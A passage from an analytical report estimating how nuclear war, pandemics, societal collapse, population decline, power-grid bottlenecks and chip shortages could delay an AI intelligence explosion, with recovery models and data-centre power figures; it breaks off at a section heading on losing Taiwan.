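Where a disaster happens matters as well as how many people it kills. Participants in the 2024 nuclear study thought a nuclear catastrophe was most likely to involve Russia and NATO, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over that conflict and four others: China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A war between India and Pakistan might kill tens of millions of people but leave American and Chinese data centres standing. If we weight the five conflicts equally and count only the three that directly involve the United States or China, the experts' 5% probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 falls to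 3%. This ignores indirect effects, such as smoke from burning cities reducing harvests around the world.

A death-toll threshold can also exclude disasters that would delay AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that a war, whatever its death toll, would delay transformative AGI past 2043. That is about 1.8% a year, roughly seven times the experts' rate for a nuclear catastrophe. Their figure is higher because it includes conventional wars, such as one over Taiwan that cut off most of the supply of AI chips, and because they expected the approach of AGI to make war more likely. They also counted any delay past 2043, so a fairly short interruption could qualify if AGI were otherwise due in 2042. They put the chance of a similar delay from pandemics at 10%. Both estimates are the judgements of only two people, but they concern delay to AGI, which is the relevant outcome here.

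Caviola and Saad surveyed experts on digital minds. When participants explained their forecasts in their own words, a pre-emptive catastrophe was "by far" the barrier they mentioned most often. The survey report defines this as a catastrophe that prevents the creation of digital minds, so it excludes smaller disasters.

Participants explained their forecasts but did not estimate each barrier separately, so it is less clear how likely they thought such a catastrophe was. Their median answers give a rough upper limit. They put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that anyone will ever create them at 73%. This implies that if digital minds are possible, the chance that someone creates them is about 81% (73/90). The remaining 19% or so covers all the practical barriers together, including catastrophe, regulation, a decision not to build digital minds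 and the difficulty of building them.

Two features of the survey make it less useful for estimating how likely defeaters are. The participants probably included a disproportionate number of people who consider digital minds likely or important. They also counted human loss of control as a pre-emptive catastrophe, but if humans lose control to a superintelligent AI, the explosion has already happened.

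A forecaster still has to multiply each of these figures by the chance that the disaster would stop AI work. The experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe within five years at 1.2%. If 60% of such wars would stop work at all the leading developers, the chance that a nuclear war stops the work is about 0.7%. The chance that the disaster would stop AI work matters much more for epidemics. If AI has the abilities that worried the experts, the chance of a human-caused epidemic within five years is 7%, but if only one in 50 of those epidemics were severe enough to stop AI work, the chance that one stops it would be about 0.14%. The 60% and the one in 50 are illustrations, and none of these surveys asked for either number. An error in them could change the answer more than the choice between experts and superforecasters.

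## How long a disaster would set AI back

A nuclear war might delay an intelligence explosion by two years or two centuries, depending on what it destroyed and how quickly survivors could replace it. Disasters fall into four grades, based on what AI development would lose.

| Grade of disaster | What AI development loses | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted investment and trade | Capital, and deliveries of chips and equipment | Staff, factories, power stations and records |
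| Loss of leading industrial regions | Many of the specialists, factories, data centres and power stations, and much of the capital | Industry elsewhere, published research and copies of software |
| Collapse of industrial society | Power grids, chip factories, research teams, capital and most digital records | Some people with technical knowledge, books, scrap metal and machines to copy |
| Extinction | Everyone who could do the work | Buildings, and records that nobody can use |

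Extinction would end AI development for good, unless AI systems could already run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. The other three grades of disaster would delay it. The simplest estimate of the delay is the time the economy would take to recover.

### A simple recovery model

Suppose a disaster reduces output by a fraction *f*, and output then grows at a rate *g* each year. After *t* years, output is (1 − *f*)(1 + *g*)^*t* times its old level. It is back at the old level when this equals 1, so

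*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

Recovering from a 50% loss at 3% growth a year takes ln(2)/ln(1.03), or about 23 years. The table gives recovery times for other cases.

| Loss of output | 1% growth | 3% growth | 8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 70 | 23 | 9 |
| 90% | 231 | 78 | 30 |
| 99% | 463 | 156 | 60 |

If AI progress stops until output returns to its old level and then continues at its old pace, the disaster delays AI by the time output takes to regrow, plus any period before growth resumes.

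The model leaves out supply chains. A country could produce as much food, housing and steel as before and still lack one machine that chip factories need. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would reduce the supply of AI chips by a much larger fraction than it would reduce world output. The delay then depends on how long it takes to replace what was lost, which may be much longer than the general recovery takes.

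A disaster might also change priorities. Survivors might spend everything on food and shelter, so that AI work resumes long after the economy has begun to grow. Or a government might decide that it needs AI more than ever and devote more of its output to it. If output halves but the share spent on AI doubles, spending on AI stays the same.

War can increase demand for computing. During the Second World War, the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and Britain built the Colossus machines to help break German ciphers. A war that left the main AI developers undamaged could therefore make an intelligence explosion happen sooner.

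### Lost investment and lost regions

COVID-19 disrupted trade and travel almost everywhere, but it did not reduce investment in computing. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, while semiconductor sales rose by more than 6%. The chip company Nvidia more than doubled its data-centre revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2021, partly because it bought another company, Mellanox. People who had to stay at home needed more computing. However, carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, so a pandemic can still cause shortages for particular buyers.

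Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected an economic depression to delay AI through "chilled investment". In the milder downturn that followed the 2008 financial crisis, semiconductor sales fell by about 9% in 2009 but were well above their old level in 2010. AI developers that rely on borrowed money might suffer more than the chip industry did then, but their staff, factories and research would still be there when lending resumed. A delay of a few years therefore seems more likely than one of decades.

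Economies have also recovered quickly from the loss of industrial regions. France's output fell by about a third during the First World War and was back at its old level by the early 1920s. Japan's output roughly halved between 1943 and 1945, then grew by around 9% a year and regained its wartime peak by about 1953. At 3% growth, that recovery would have taken 23 years instead of about eight.

Individual cities restored basic services even faster. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez, who researches recovery from global catastrophes, says the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki burned or flattened about 90% of the buildings. Yet some trains were running on about the second day, she says, and homes still standing had power within about a month.

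These recoveries had outside help. The rest of Japan could send engineers and materials to the two cities. Japan received American aid, sold supplies to the US military during the Korean War, and imported technology from countries that World War II had barely damaged. If a future war wrecked the United States, Europe, China and the rest of East Asia together, no undamaged industrial power would be left to help, and growth of 9% a year would be much harder to achieve.

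### Nuclear winter and famine

A nuclear war could also badly damage countries that no missile hits. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the planet for about a decade. Climate scientists have simulated six levels of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would remain.

In the smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons. Calories from the main crops fall by 7% over the first five years, and 255 million people have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest case, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and the two sides use 4,400 weapons. The explosions themselves kill 360 million people. Crop calories fall by about 90% within four years, and 5.3 billion people, about 80% of the population in the model, have no food.

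A war between India and Pakistan might set AI back more than its location suggests. In the worst scenario, with 500 nuclear weapons, available food falls by about 80% in both the United States and China. Starving countries might be unable to staff their data centres or keep them powered.

These estimates pessimistically assume that international food trade stops, people eat all stored food in the first year, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. The simulations also leave out foods that need little sunlight. Morgan Rivers and colleagues found in 2024 that adapting food production and keeping trade open could greatly reduce the famine. In other ways the estimates are too optimistic, because they do not account for the fuel, fertiliser and equipment that farmers would probably lose.

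Scientists also disagree about the amount of soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires in a war between India and Pakistan, and concluded in 2018 that most of the soot would stay too low in the atmosphere to cause severe cooling. Defenders of the higher estimates replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. Nobody can settle this by experiment, but smoke from large forest fires in Canada and Australia rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, as the soot in the simulations does.

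For AI, the dispute is partly about whether the cold would add ten years to the delay. If a war halved world output, recovery at 3% growth a year would take about 23 years, or about 33 if the cold first prevented any growth for a decade. Famine would also make the initial loss larger. If output fell by 80%, recovery would take about 64 years, including the decade without growth.

### Rebuilding after a collapse

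The historical examples are less useful for the third grade of disaster, because industrial society has never collapsed worldwide. Rodriguez defines such a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and government, for more than six months.

She doubts that even a pandemic that killed half of humanity would cause a collapse. Four billion people would remain, with their roads and power stations intact, and she expects they would keep critical systems running in at least some regions. Most of the experts she consulted agreed. Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilisation, is among those who think collapse likely, because modern economies depend on so many connected systems.

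The Black Death gives Rodriguez some support. It killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, yet farming, trade and government continued, and survivors in England earned higher wages. But plague kept returning, and England didn't regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century. Advanced chip factories may also be less adaptable than a medieval economy, since they need thousands of specialised suppliers and enough customers to pay for them.

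After a collapse, survivors would have what Dartnell calls a grace period, in which they could live on leftover supplies while learning to farm. The more people had died, the longer the supplies would last. Rodriguez thinks stored food could last for years if 99% of people died and survivors ate the most perishable food first.

Much of what AI developers need would not last through a long recovery. Data centres would be useless without power and spare parts. The Long Now Foundation quotes a similar point about Roman aqueducts, which were worthless without a society to maintain them. Hard drives and solid-state memory usually fail or lose their data within decades. If restoring power and computing took longer than that, survivors would probably lose the trained models and have to rely on printed descriptions of how they were built.

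Knowledge in people's heads would be more durable. Rodriguez roughly calculated that many chemists with doctorates would remain even if 99% of people died. She thinks critical skills would be certain to disappear only if around 99.99% died, and that the most useful knowledge is generally also the most widespread. That is truer of basic medicine than of chip manufacturing, in which a few companies hold much of the practical knowledge. Very small groups can also lose skills over generations, as some Polynesian islanders apparently lost the ability to build boats.

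Rodriguez's best guess is that survivors would need a couple of thousand years at most to recover today's level of technology. They would know that advanced technology was possible and would have examples to take apart. She also thinks the population could recover from a 90% loss in about 100 years if it grew at the record rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a rate she associates with agricultural societies. Recovering in 240 years would require growth of almost 1% a year. World population grew by less than 0.1% a year on average in the millennia before 1700, and at 0.1% a tenfold increase takes about 2,300 years. Survivors with plenty of empty farmland and some modern medicine could probably grow their population faster than that, but 240 years looks optimistic.

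The main argument against recovery is that earlier generations have burned the coal and oil that were easiest to extract. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) is optimistic about recovery, except in a world that has used up its fossil fuels. He notes that Dartnell also concludes that industrialising again without them would be difficult. According to Clover's (2022) review of his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wants to leave accessible fossil fuels in the ground partly so that survivors could use them. Clover thinks many readers would find this reason for cutting emissions absurd, or at least too abstract. This objection to the policy's justification doesn't show that survivors could manage without coal.

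The main difficulty in rebuilding industry without fossil fuels is producing enough heat. In an essay quoted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell writes that mirrors can concentrate sunlight to run some industrial processes, but that it is hard to reach the temperature of a blast furnace this way. Industry therefore has to burn something, but it could burn charcoal, which Brazil still uses to make some of its iron. The supply of wood would limit charcoal production, particularly if survivors also needed land for food.

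The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic in *The Precipice* (2020). He doubts that civilisation was a fluke, because isolated peoples have established it independently at least seven times. He also thinks survivors would find coal easier to reach through abandoned mines than people did in the eighteenth century, and that reforging scrap iron is much easier than smelting ore. This is a good argument that survivors could start rebuilding if the disaster happened soon. It gets weaker as people burn more of the remaining coal, and it leaves open whether enough coal would be left to rebuild as far as chip factories.

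A collapse might therefore delay AI by several centuries or by a few thousand years, and the evidence does not narrow the range much. Rodriguez calls her research a first step, and she spent five to ten hours on the section about surviving without food, water and power systems.

She has stronger grounds for thinking that collapse would not lead directly to extinction. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. A lasting global winter or a spreading disease would threaten many groups at once, making the true chance higher. Even so, she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than survival only when a disaster leaves between 8,000 and 80,000 people.

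### A slow decline in population

AI progress could also stall without any disaster. Women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and the world population will eventually shrink if this spreads and continues. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that innovation would then stop, because how fast people find new ideas depends on the size of the economy.

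Hanson cites a growth model by the economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*. In one version, the yearly growth rate of knowledge is

α*N*^λ / *A*^β

where *N* is the number of people, *A* is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. More people find more ideas. The exponent λ allows for the possibility that doubling the number of people less than doubles the rate of discovery, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If the population shrinks at a constant rate η, the top of the fraction keeps falling and growth fades away. Knowledge approaches a ceiling of

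(1 + β*g*/(λη))^(1/β)

times its starting level, where *g* is now the initial growth rate of knowledge. Jones uses estimates of β = 3 and λ = 1. If knowledge starts out growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times the present level. Knowledge gets halfway there in about 50 years. Jones gives halfway times of 85 to 133 years for this version of the model, which his formula produces when the population shrinks by 0.5% a year.

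A reader objected to Hanson that a smaller population would still innovate, only more slowly. In Jones's model, new ideas do keep arriving every year, but the yearly additions shrink so fast that total knowledge never passes a fixed limit. If AI requires more knowledge than that, it will never be developed unless the population grows again.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the economy keeps growing for 30 years, doubling every *D* years, and then shrinks, halving every *H* years. The shrinking economy's total future output equals what a growing one would produce in *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years. With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, this is about 43 years. Adding the first 30 gives as much innovation as 73 years of continued growth. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92 years.

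Hanson thinks reaching human-level AI within that limit would be quite a challenge. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he calls it an "off chance" and expects the pause to last several centuries. Groups with many children, such as the Amish, would eventually make the population grow again, but he expects them to discard many modern values and innovations. Innovation would not return to its old rate until the economy had regained its former size.

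Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on how far away AI is. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, records his earlier view that human-level AI was probably at least a century off. Most of the forecasts described above give much earlier dates, and even the experts' median of 2050 falls within the 30 years of growth that Hanson allows. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below the replacement level.

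AI might also replace the missing researchers before it reaches human level at everything. In Jones's equation, machines that find ideas would add to *N*, so the effective number of researchers could rise while the number of people fell. Jones accepts that AI could keep growth going, and says that his results are not a forecast. He is less hopeful about education, and told Stanford's business school that one highly educated person could hardly make up for a billion people. The economist Samuel Kortum, in comments on Jones's work at the Hoover Institution, argued that making better use of existing talent would at least delay the problem.

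Population decline is therefore a weak reason to expect a delay if AI is 10 or 20 years away. It would matter more after a serious disaster. If a war set AI back by several decades, survivors might have to rebuild while birth rates were still low, and the economy might grow by 1% a year instead of 3%. Recovering from a 50% loss would then take 70 years.

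## Whether electricity and the grid would stop the acceleration

AI developers can run short of electricity even if no disaster happens and the economy keeps growing. The heads of the largest AI companies say they cannot get as much as they will need. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger clusters of AI chips if it could get the energy. How much a power shortage would delay an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the growth in computation comes from using more power.

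### From power to computation

The amount of computation a developer can do is

computation = power × efficiency × running time

Power is the rate at which the chips and their cooling systems use energy, in watts (joules per second). Efficiency is the number of calculations the chips perform per joule.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts (MW), as much as 250,000 American households. It could perform at most 2 × 10^20 calculations a second, or about 670 billion per joule. If chips achieve about 40% of their maximum speed in a training run, as Pilz and colleagues assume, a 100-day run on Colossus would perform about 7 × 10^26 calculations.

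To perform ten times as many computations, xAI would need ten times the power, chips ten times as efficient, or a training run of almost three years. Developers have been making their runs longer, but a model that takes years to train may be out of date when it is finished. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects training times to grow by only 10–20% a year through 2030, down from 26–50% in the past. Most of the growth in computation therefore has to come from more power and more efficient chips.

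The growth rates multiply in the same way. If training computation grows 4.5-fold each year, efficiency 1.4-fold and running time 1.15-fold, power has to grow 4.5/(1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, uses this method to forecast that the largest single training runs, which drew more than 100 MW in 2025, will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Extending the trends from Pilz and colleagues gives 9 GW for the largest system in 2030. Both forecasts extend past trends, and neither shows that anyone can supply the power.

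### How much power AI uses now

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres, including those not used for AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. Brookings, an American research institution, gives the same figure and says consumption had grown by 12% a year since 2017. At that rate it would have reached about 465 TWh in 2025. In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, a little under 3% of the world's electricity.

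Data centers currently use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but their demand is very concentrated geographically. A few large sites can strain a regional grid even though they add little to global demand.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power capacity of individual sites in November 2026. The largest is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. These figures cover the computing equipment but not the cooling. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three could easily be wrong.

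The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued from New Carlisle's present size, the record would pass 4 GW in the summer of 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW. The gap could be the start of a slowdown, or it could arise because Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction has not begun. A developer that starts next month might still finish by the end of 2028.

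### Waiting for the grid

In the United States, a developer that wants to connect a data centre applies to the grid operator, which uses a computer model to check whether the new demand would overload any part of the grid at peak times. If it would, the operator estimates the cost of upgrades. If the developer decides to go ahead, the two sign an agreement and the local utility builds the upgrades.

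Grid operators generally take applications to connect in the order they arrive. Some come from developers who have no customers yet, or who have asked to connect the same project in several places to see which offer is best. When one of these projects drops out, the operator may have to repeat its studies of the projects behind it in the queue. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000.

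The best figures on waiting times are for power plants, which go through a separate but similar process. According to Works in Progress, plants that signed agreements in 2023 had typically applied 34 months earlier. The median wait for the whole process rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

Equipment takes time too. The law firm Foley & Lardner says in *The Great Power Up* that makers of large turbines often have orders stretching to 2028–2030. The IEA says a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years. The largest data centres are quicker to build, going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

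| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Grid studies and agreement (power plants) | Almost 3 years |
| New transmission line, if the site needs one | 4–8 years |
| Large transformer | 1–3 years |
| Large gas turbine | 2–4 years |
| Construction of the data centre | Under 2 years |

Several of these steps can happen at once, so the total time is less than their sum. But if connecting a data centre to the grid took as long as connecting a typical power plant, its developer could finish the building and then wait years to switch it on.

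A connection also helps only if the region has enough power plants. *Works in Progress* argues that America has the electricity for its data centres and that the difficulty is delivering it, which is true for most of the year but less so at peak times. In 2025 PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet the demand it expected. ERCOT, which supplies about 90% of Texas's electricity, forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028.

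### Ways round the queue

When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed gas turbines with a capacity of 422 MW instead of waiting for an upgrade. It planned to switch to grid power later and keep the turbines for emergencies.

A guest on the energy podcast Volts said that generating power on site now seems to be the default plan for many other developers, who will pay for it even when the generators are inefficient. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would run their own power supply off the grid. Many of these may never open, since announcing a campus is much easier than building one.

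Developers can afford inefficient generators because electricity is a small part of their costs. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimates that a 1 GW site costs $10 billion for the building and $20 billion for the chips. If the building lasts 20 years and the chips last five, that comes to $4.5 billion a year. Running the site constantly with electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would add about $0.4 billion. Tripling the electricity price would raise the total yearly cost by only about 18%, while leaving the chips idle for a year would waste $4 billion.

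Developers who avoid the grid by generating their own power have to wait for generators instead, and paying more does not get them a turbine immediately. The wait for smaller gas engines is one to three years, and they could produce more emissions for the same amount of electricity. The first companies to generate their own power could buy turbines that were already available, but if everyone tries it, turbine production becomes the new bottleneck.

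A developer could also agree to use less grid power at the busiest times. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reports an estimate by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut back for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. Local power lines could still limit new connections, but 76 GW is more than twice the capacity of about 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for all the world's AI data centres in late 2025.

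Some of the work could move to another site during those hours. Chris Dunlap, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, studied 200 hours when Northern Illinois's grid was under stress. In 198 of them, at least one other American grid region was operating normally and could have taken the load.

### If power stopped growing

Suppose these methods all failed and the largest AI systems could get no more power than they have now. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs grew 2.0-fold. Efficiency therefore accounted for growth of 2.5/2.0, or 1.25-fold. With power frozen, only that part would remain. The time needed for a tenfold gain in performance would be

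ln(10)/ln(1.25) = about 10 years

At the old rate it takes ln(10)/ln(2.5), or about 2.5 years.

The ten-year figure may be too pessimistic. Pilz and colleagues measured efficiency directly and found that it grew 1.34-fold a year. This differs from the earlier figure because each growth rate was estimated separately, with its own error. Efficiency seems to have improved slightly faster since 2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while power has doubled every ten, which implies that efficiency grew about 1.43-fold a year.

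| Basis | Yearly efficiency gain | Tenfold gain, power growing | Tenfold gain, power frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, performance divided by power | 1.25 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Pilz and colleagues, measured directly | 1.34 | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| Epoch AI, largest sites since 2024 | 1.43 | 2 years | 6.5 years |

These figures all assume that developers keep replacing old chips with better ones. If their stock of chips were fixed as well as their power, their hardware would stop improving.

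Better algorithms would partly offset a freeze in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is computation multiplied by this gain in efficiency. With frozen power, computation would grow 1.25-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 3.75-fold (1.25 × 3) instead of 7.5-fold. A tenfold increase in effective compute would take 1.7 years instead of 1.1.

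GPT-4 took at least 100,000 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. Another increase of that size would take about nine years if the power supply stayed fixed and about six if it kept growing. That three-year delay is serious, but much smaller than the fourfold slowdown in hardware alone might suggest.

It is uncertain whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use power. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. A developer that stopped serving users would have 1.5 times as much power for training and experiments, but it would lose the revenue that pays for them. But AI systems that could do the research themselves might find better algorithms faster than people do now. An intelligence explosion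 would rely heavily on this, so the figure of a threefold gain each year may be too low for that period.

### Whether power is the binding constraint

A binding constraint is an input that limits output, so more of anything else would make little difference. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, calls access to electricity "the binding constraint" on computing capacity. It says data-centre developers are focused entirely on how quickly they can get power. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* goes further, calling power the significant binding constraint on AI progress as a whole.

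In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because developers can pay to get round it. The growth of the largest sites supports this, as the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months while people have been warning about power shortages. Developers might have built even more with unlimited electricity, so CSIS could still be right that power was the constraint. If so, it slowed growth but did not come close to stopping it.

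Past growth is weaker evidence about much larger sites. Pilz and colleagues thought a 2 GW system was likely feasible in 2028, but they expected a 9 GW system in 2030 to face severe difficulties with permits and equipment. They concluded that power, rather than chips or money, would probably be the main limit on the growth of AI supercomputers.

Developers could avoid needing such a large site by splitting a training run across several smaller ones. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done this. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each would need less than 1 GW, which is less than the largest site operating today uses. The run would still need 10 GW in total, but no single region would have to supply all of it.

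A government could also give AI priority over other users of electricity. Epoch AI examined a national AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme and concluded that for a while power would not be much of a bottleneck compared with chips.

Much of this argument concerns only the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, visited China's AI centres and found that people there took available energy for granted. According to the blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, China added 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. The comparison overstates China's lead, because wind and solar farms produce well below their full capacity on average. Even so, Chinese developers would have plenty of electricity during an American power shortage, although they have fewer advanced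 chips to use it on.

### The Texas pause and local opposition

Money is less useful when the authorities stop approving grid connections. Texas paused approvals in August 2026, after a long build-up of applications. By October 2025, data centres seeking to connect to the state's ERCOT grid had a combined demand of 143.5 GW, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. Many of those projects were probably speculative or duplicates, so the real demand was smaller.

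A pause on approvals delays projects awaiting approval but does not turn off data centres already running. Suppose a developer planned to increase its power capacity 2.3-fold over a year, about the current rate for the largest sites, and a year-long pause blocked a fifth of the new capacity. Its capacity would still roughly double. If it then grew at the planned rate, it would reach its original target less than two months late.

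Older pauses elsewhere lasted longer, but they also ended. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter efficiency rules. Ireland's grid operator effectively closed the Dublin area to new data centres in 2022, but in late 2025 the Irish regulator made new connections possible again for data centres that provide their own generation or storage. Neither country had a leading AI developer, so these cases don't show what a government would do if a pause threatened its position in AI.

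Opposition also comes from people who live near proposed sites or worry about their electricity bills. In PJM's region, the cost of ensuring there would be enough power plants rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Data centres contributed to the growth in demand, and customers ultimately pay much of this cost.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, including $46 billion that were delayed. Minnesota's legislature restricted data centres' use of electricity and water. American Experiment's *Boom or bust?*, which opposes the restrictions, cites a state representative who said that Amazon then withdrew several projects. Some places have imposed moratoria, and the newsletter *Faster, Please!* links to a report of lawsuits that challenge them as unconstitutional.

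A town or state can block a data centre, but this reduces the total supply of computation only if the developer cannot build elsewhere. Local opposition would have to spread to most places with suitable land and power to become a national obstacle.

### Whether the world has enough energy

Chalmers expected energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, although he noted that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum because resources such as energy are limited. He also thought AI+ systems would probably find new ways to exploit energy.

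Whether he is right depends on how much more power each generation needs. If 415 TWh is 1.5% of the world's electricity, the total is about 28,000 TWh a year, or an average of 3,200 GW. That is about 107 times the 30 GW capacity of AI data centres in late 2025. AI would use all the world's electricity after fewer than seven generations if each needed twice as much power as the last, and after about two if each needed ten times as much.

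Solar farms on 1% of the world's land, averaging 10 watts per square metre, would supply about 15,000 GW, almost five times present electricity consumption. But even that would not cover a third tenfold increase. Chalmers's claim of "many generations" is therefore too optimistic if every generation needs far more power than the one before, but much more plausible if better chips and algorithms provide most of the improvement.

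The human brain shows that human-level intelligence doesn't inherently require a power station. It runs on about 20 watts, so the power that New Carlisle's computers can draw would supply about 50 million brains. AI systems need not work like brains, and nobody knows how much energy a mind far above the human level would need. But a lack of energy would block superintelligence only if even the most efficient design needed more energy than the world could ever supply, and there is no good evidence that it would.

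Delays in connecting new power are a more immediate problem, but they can only slow the explosion. Sites already connected keep running, and chips and algorithms keep improving even in years when no new site opens. A power shortage would block the explosion only if it permanently left every capable builder with too little supply. Only a lasting prohibition or collapse seems likely to cause such a shortage, and the prohibition or collapse would then be the real obstacle.

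The delay could still be several years. Suppose superintelligence requires 100 times as much computation as the largest sites provide today. At the recent growth rates Epoch AI reports, developers would reach that level in about 3.9 years. If their electricity supply grew by only 30% a year instead of 130%, they would need about 7.4 years, which is three and a half years longer. Forecasts based on trends in compute, such as the AI Futures Project's, may already include part of that slowdown.

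Growth in the power supply matters less if the explosion is very fast. If AI systems went from human level to superintelligence within a year, they would have to rely mostly on power stations and data centres that already existed or were nearly finished. An AI+ might design a better power station, as Chalmers expected, but it would not be built in time. The systems would have to rely on better algorithms and on the power that developers had secured beforehand.

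## Whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration

Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and most of their production depends on Taiwan, whereas almost any country can generate electricity from gas, sunlight or uranium. A sudden loss of supply is therefore easier to imagine for chips than for power. How much it would delay an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI systems could keep improving with only the chips developers already had, and economists disagree about whether they could.

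### How companies make AI chips

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google and Amazon design some of their own, but none of the three owns a chip factory. They pay the Taiwanese company TSMC to print their designs onto silicon wafers. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. In the last step, called packaging, TSMC or one of its partners joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

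| Step | Main companies | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea |
| Packaging | TSMC and its partners | Taiwan |

A failure at any one of these steps holds up the finished product, however much the other companies produce.

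### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory was in short supply in 2026. A gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use takes up about three times as much of a wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so when manufacturers switched production to it, they had much less to sell to the makers of phones and computers. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its whole output for 2026. In January 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55–60% in one quarter. Micron stopped selling memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers.

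New memory factories take years to build, so high prices could not quickly increase supply. But AI developers can pay more than most other buyers, so a general shortage hurts phone and laptop makers first. Outbidding other buyers protects developers only while those buyers still have supplies to give up. It would help much less with advanced packaging, where AI companies already buy most of the output.

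### Losing Taiwan

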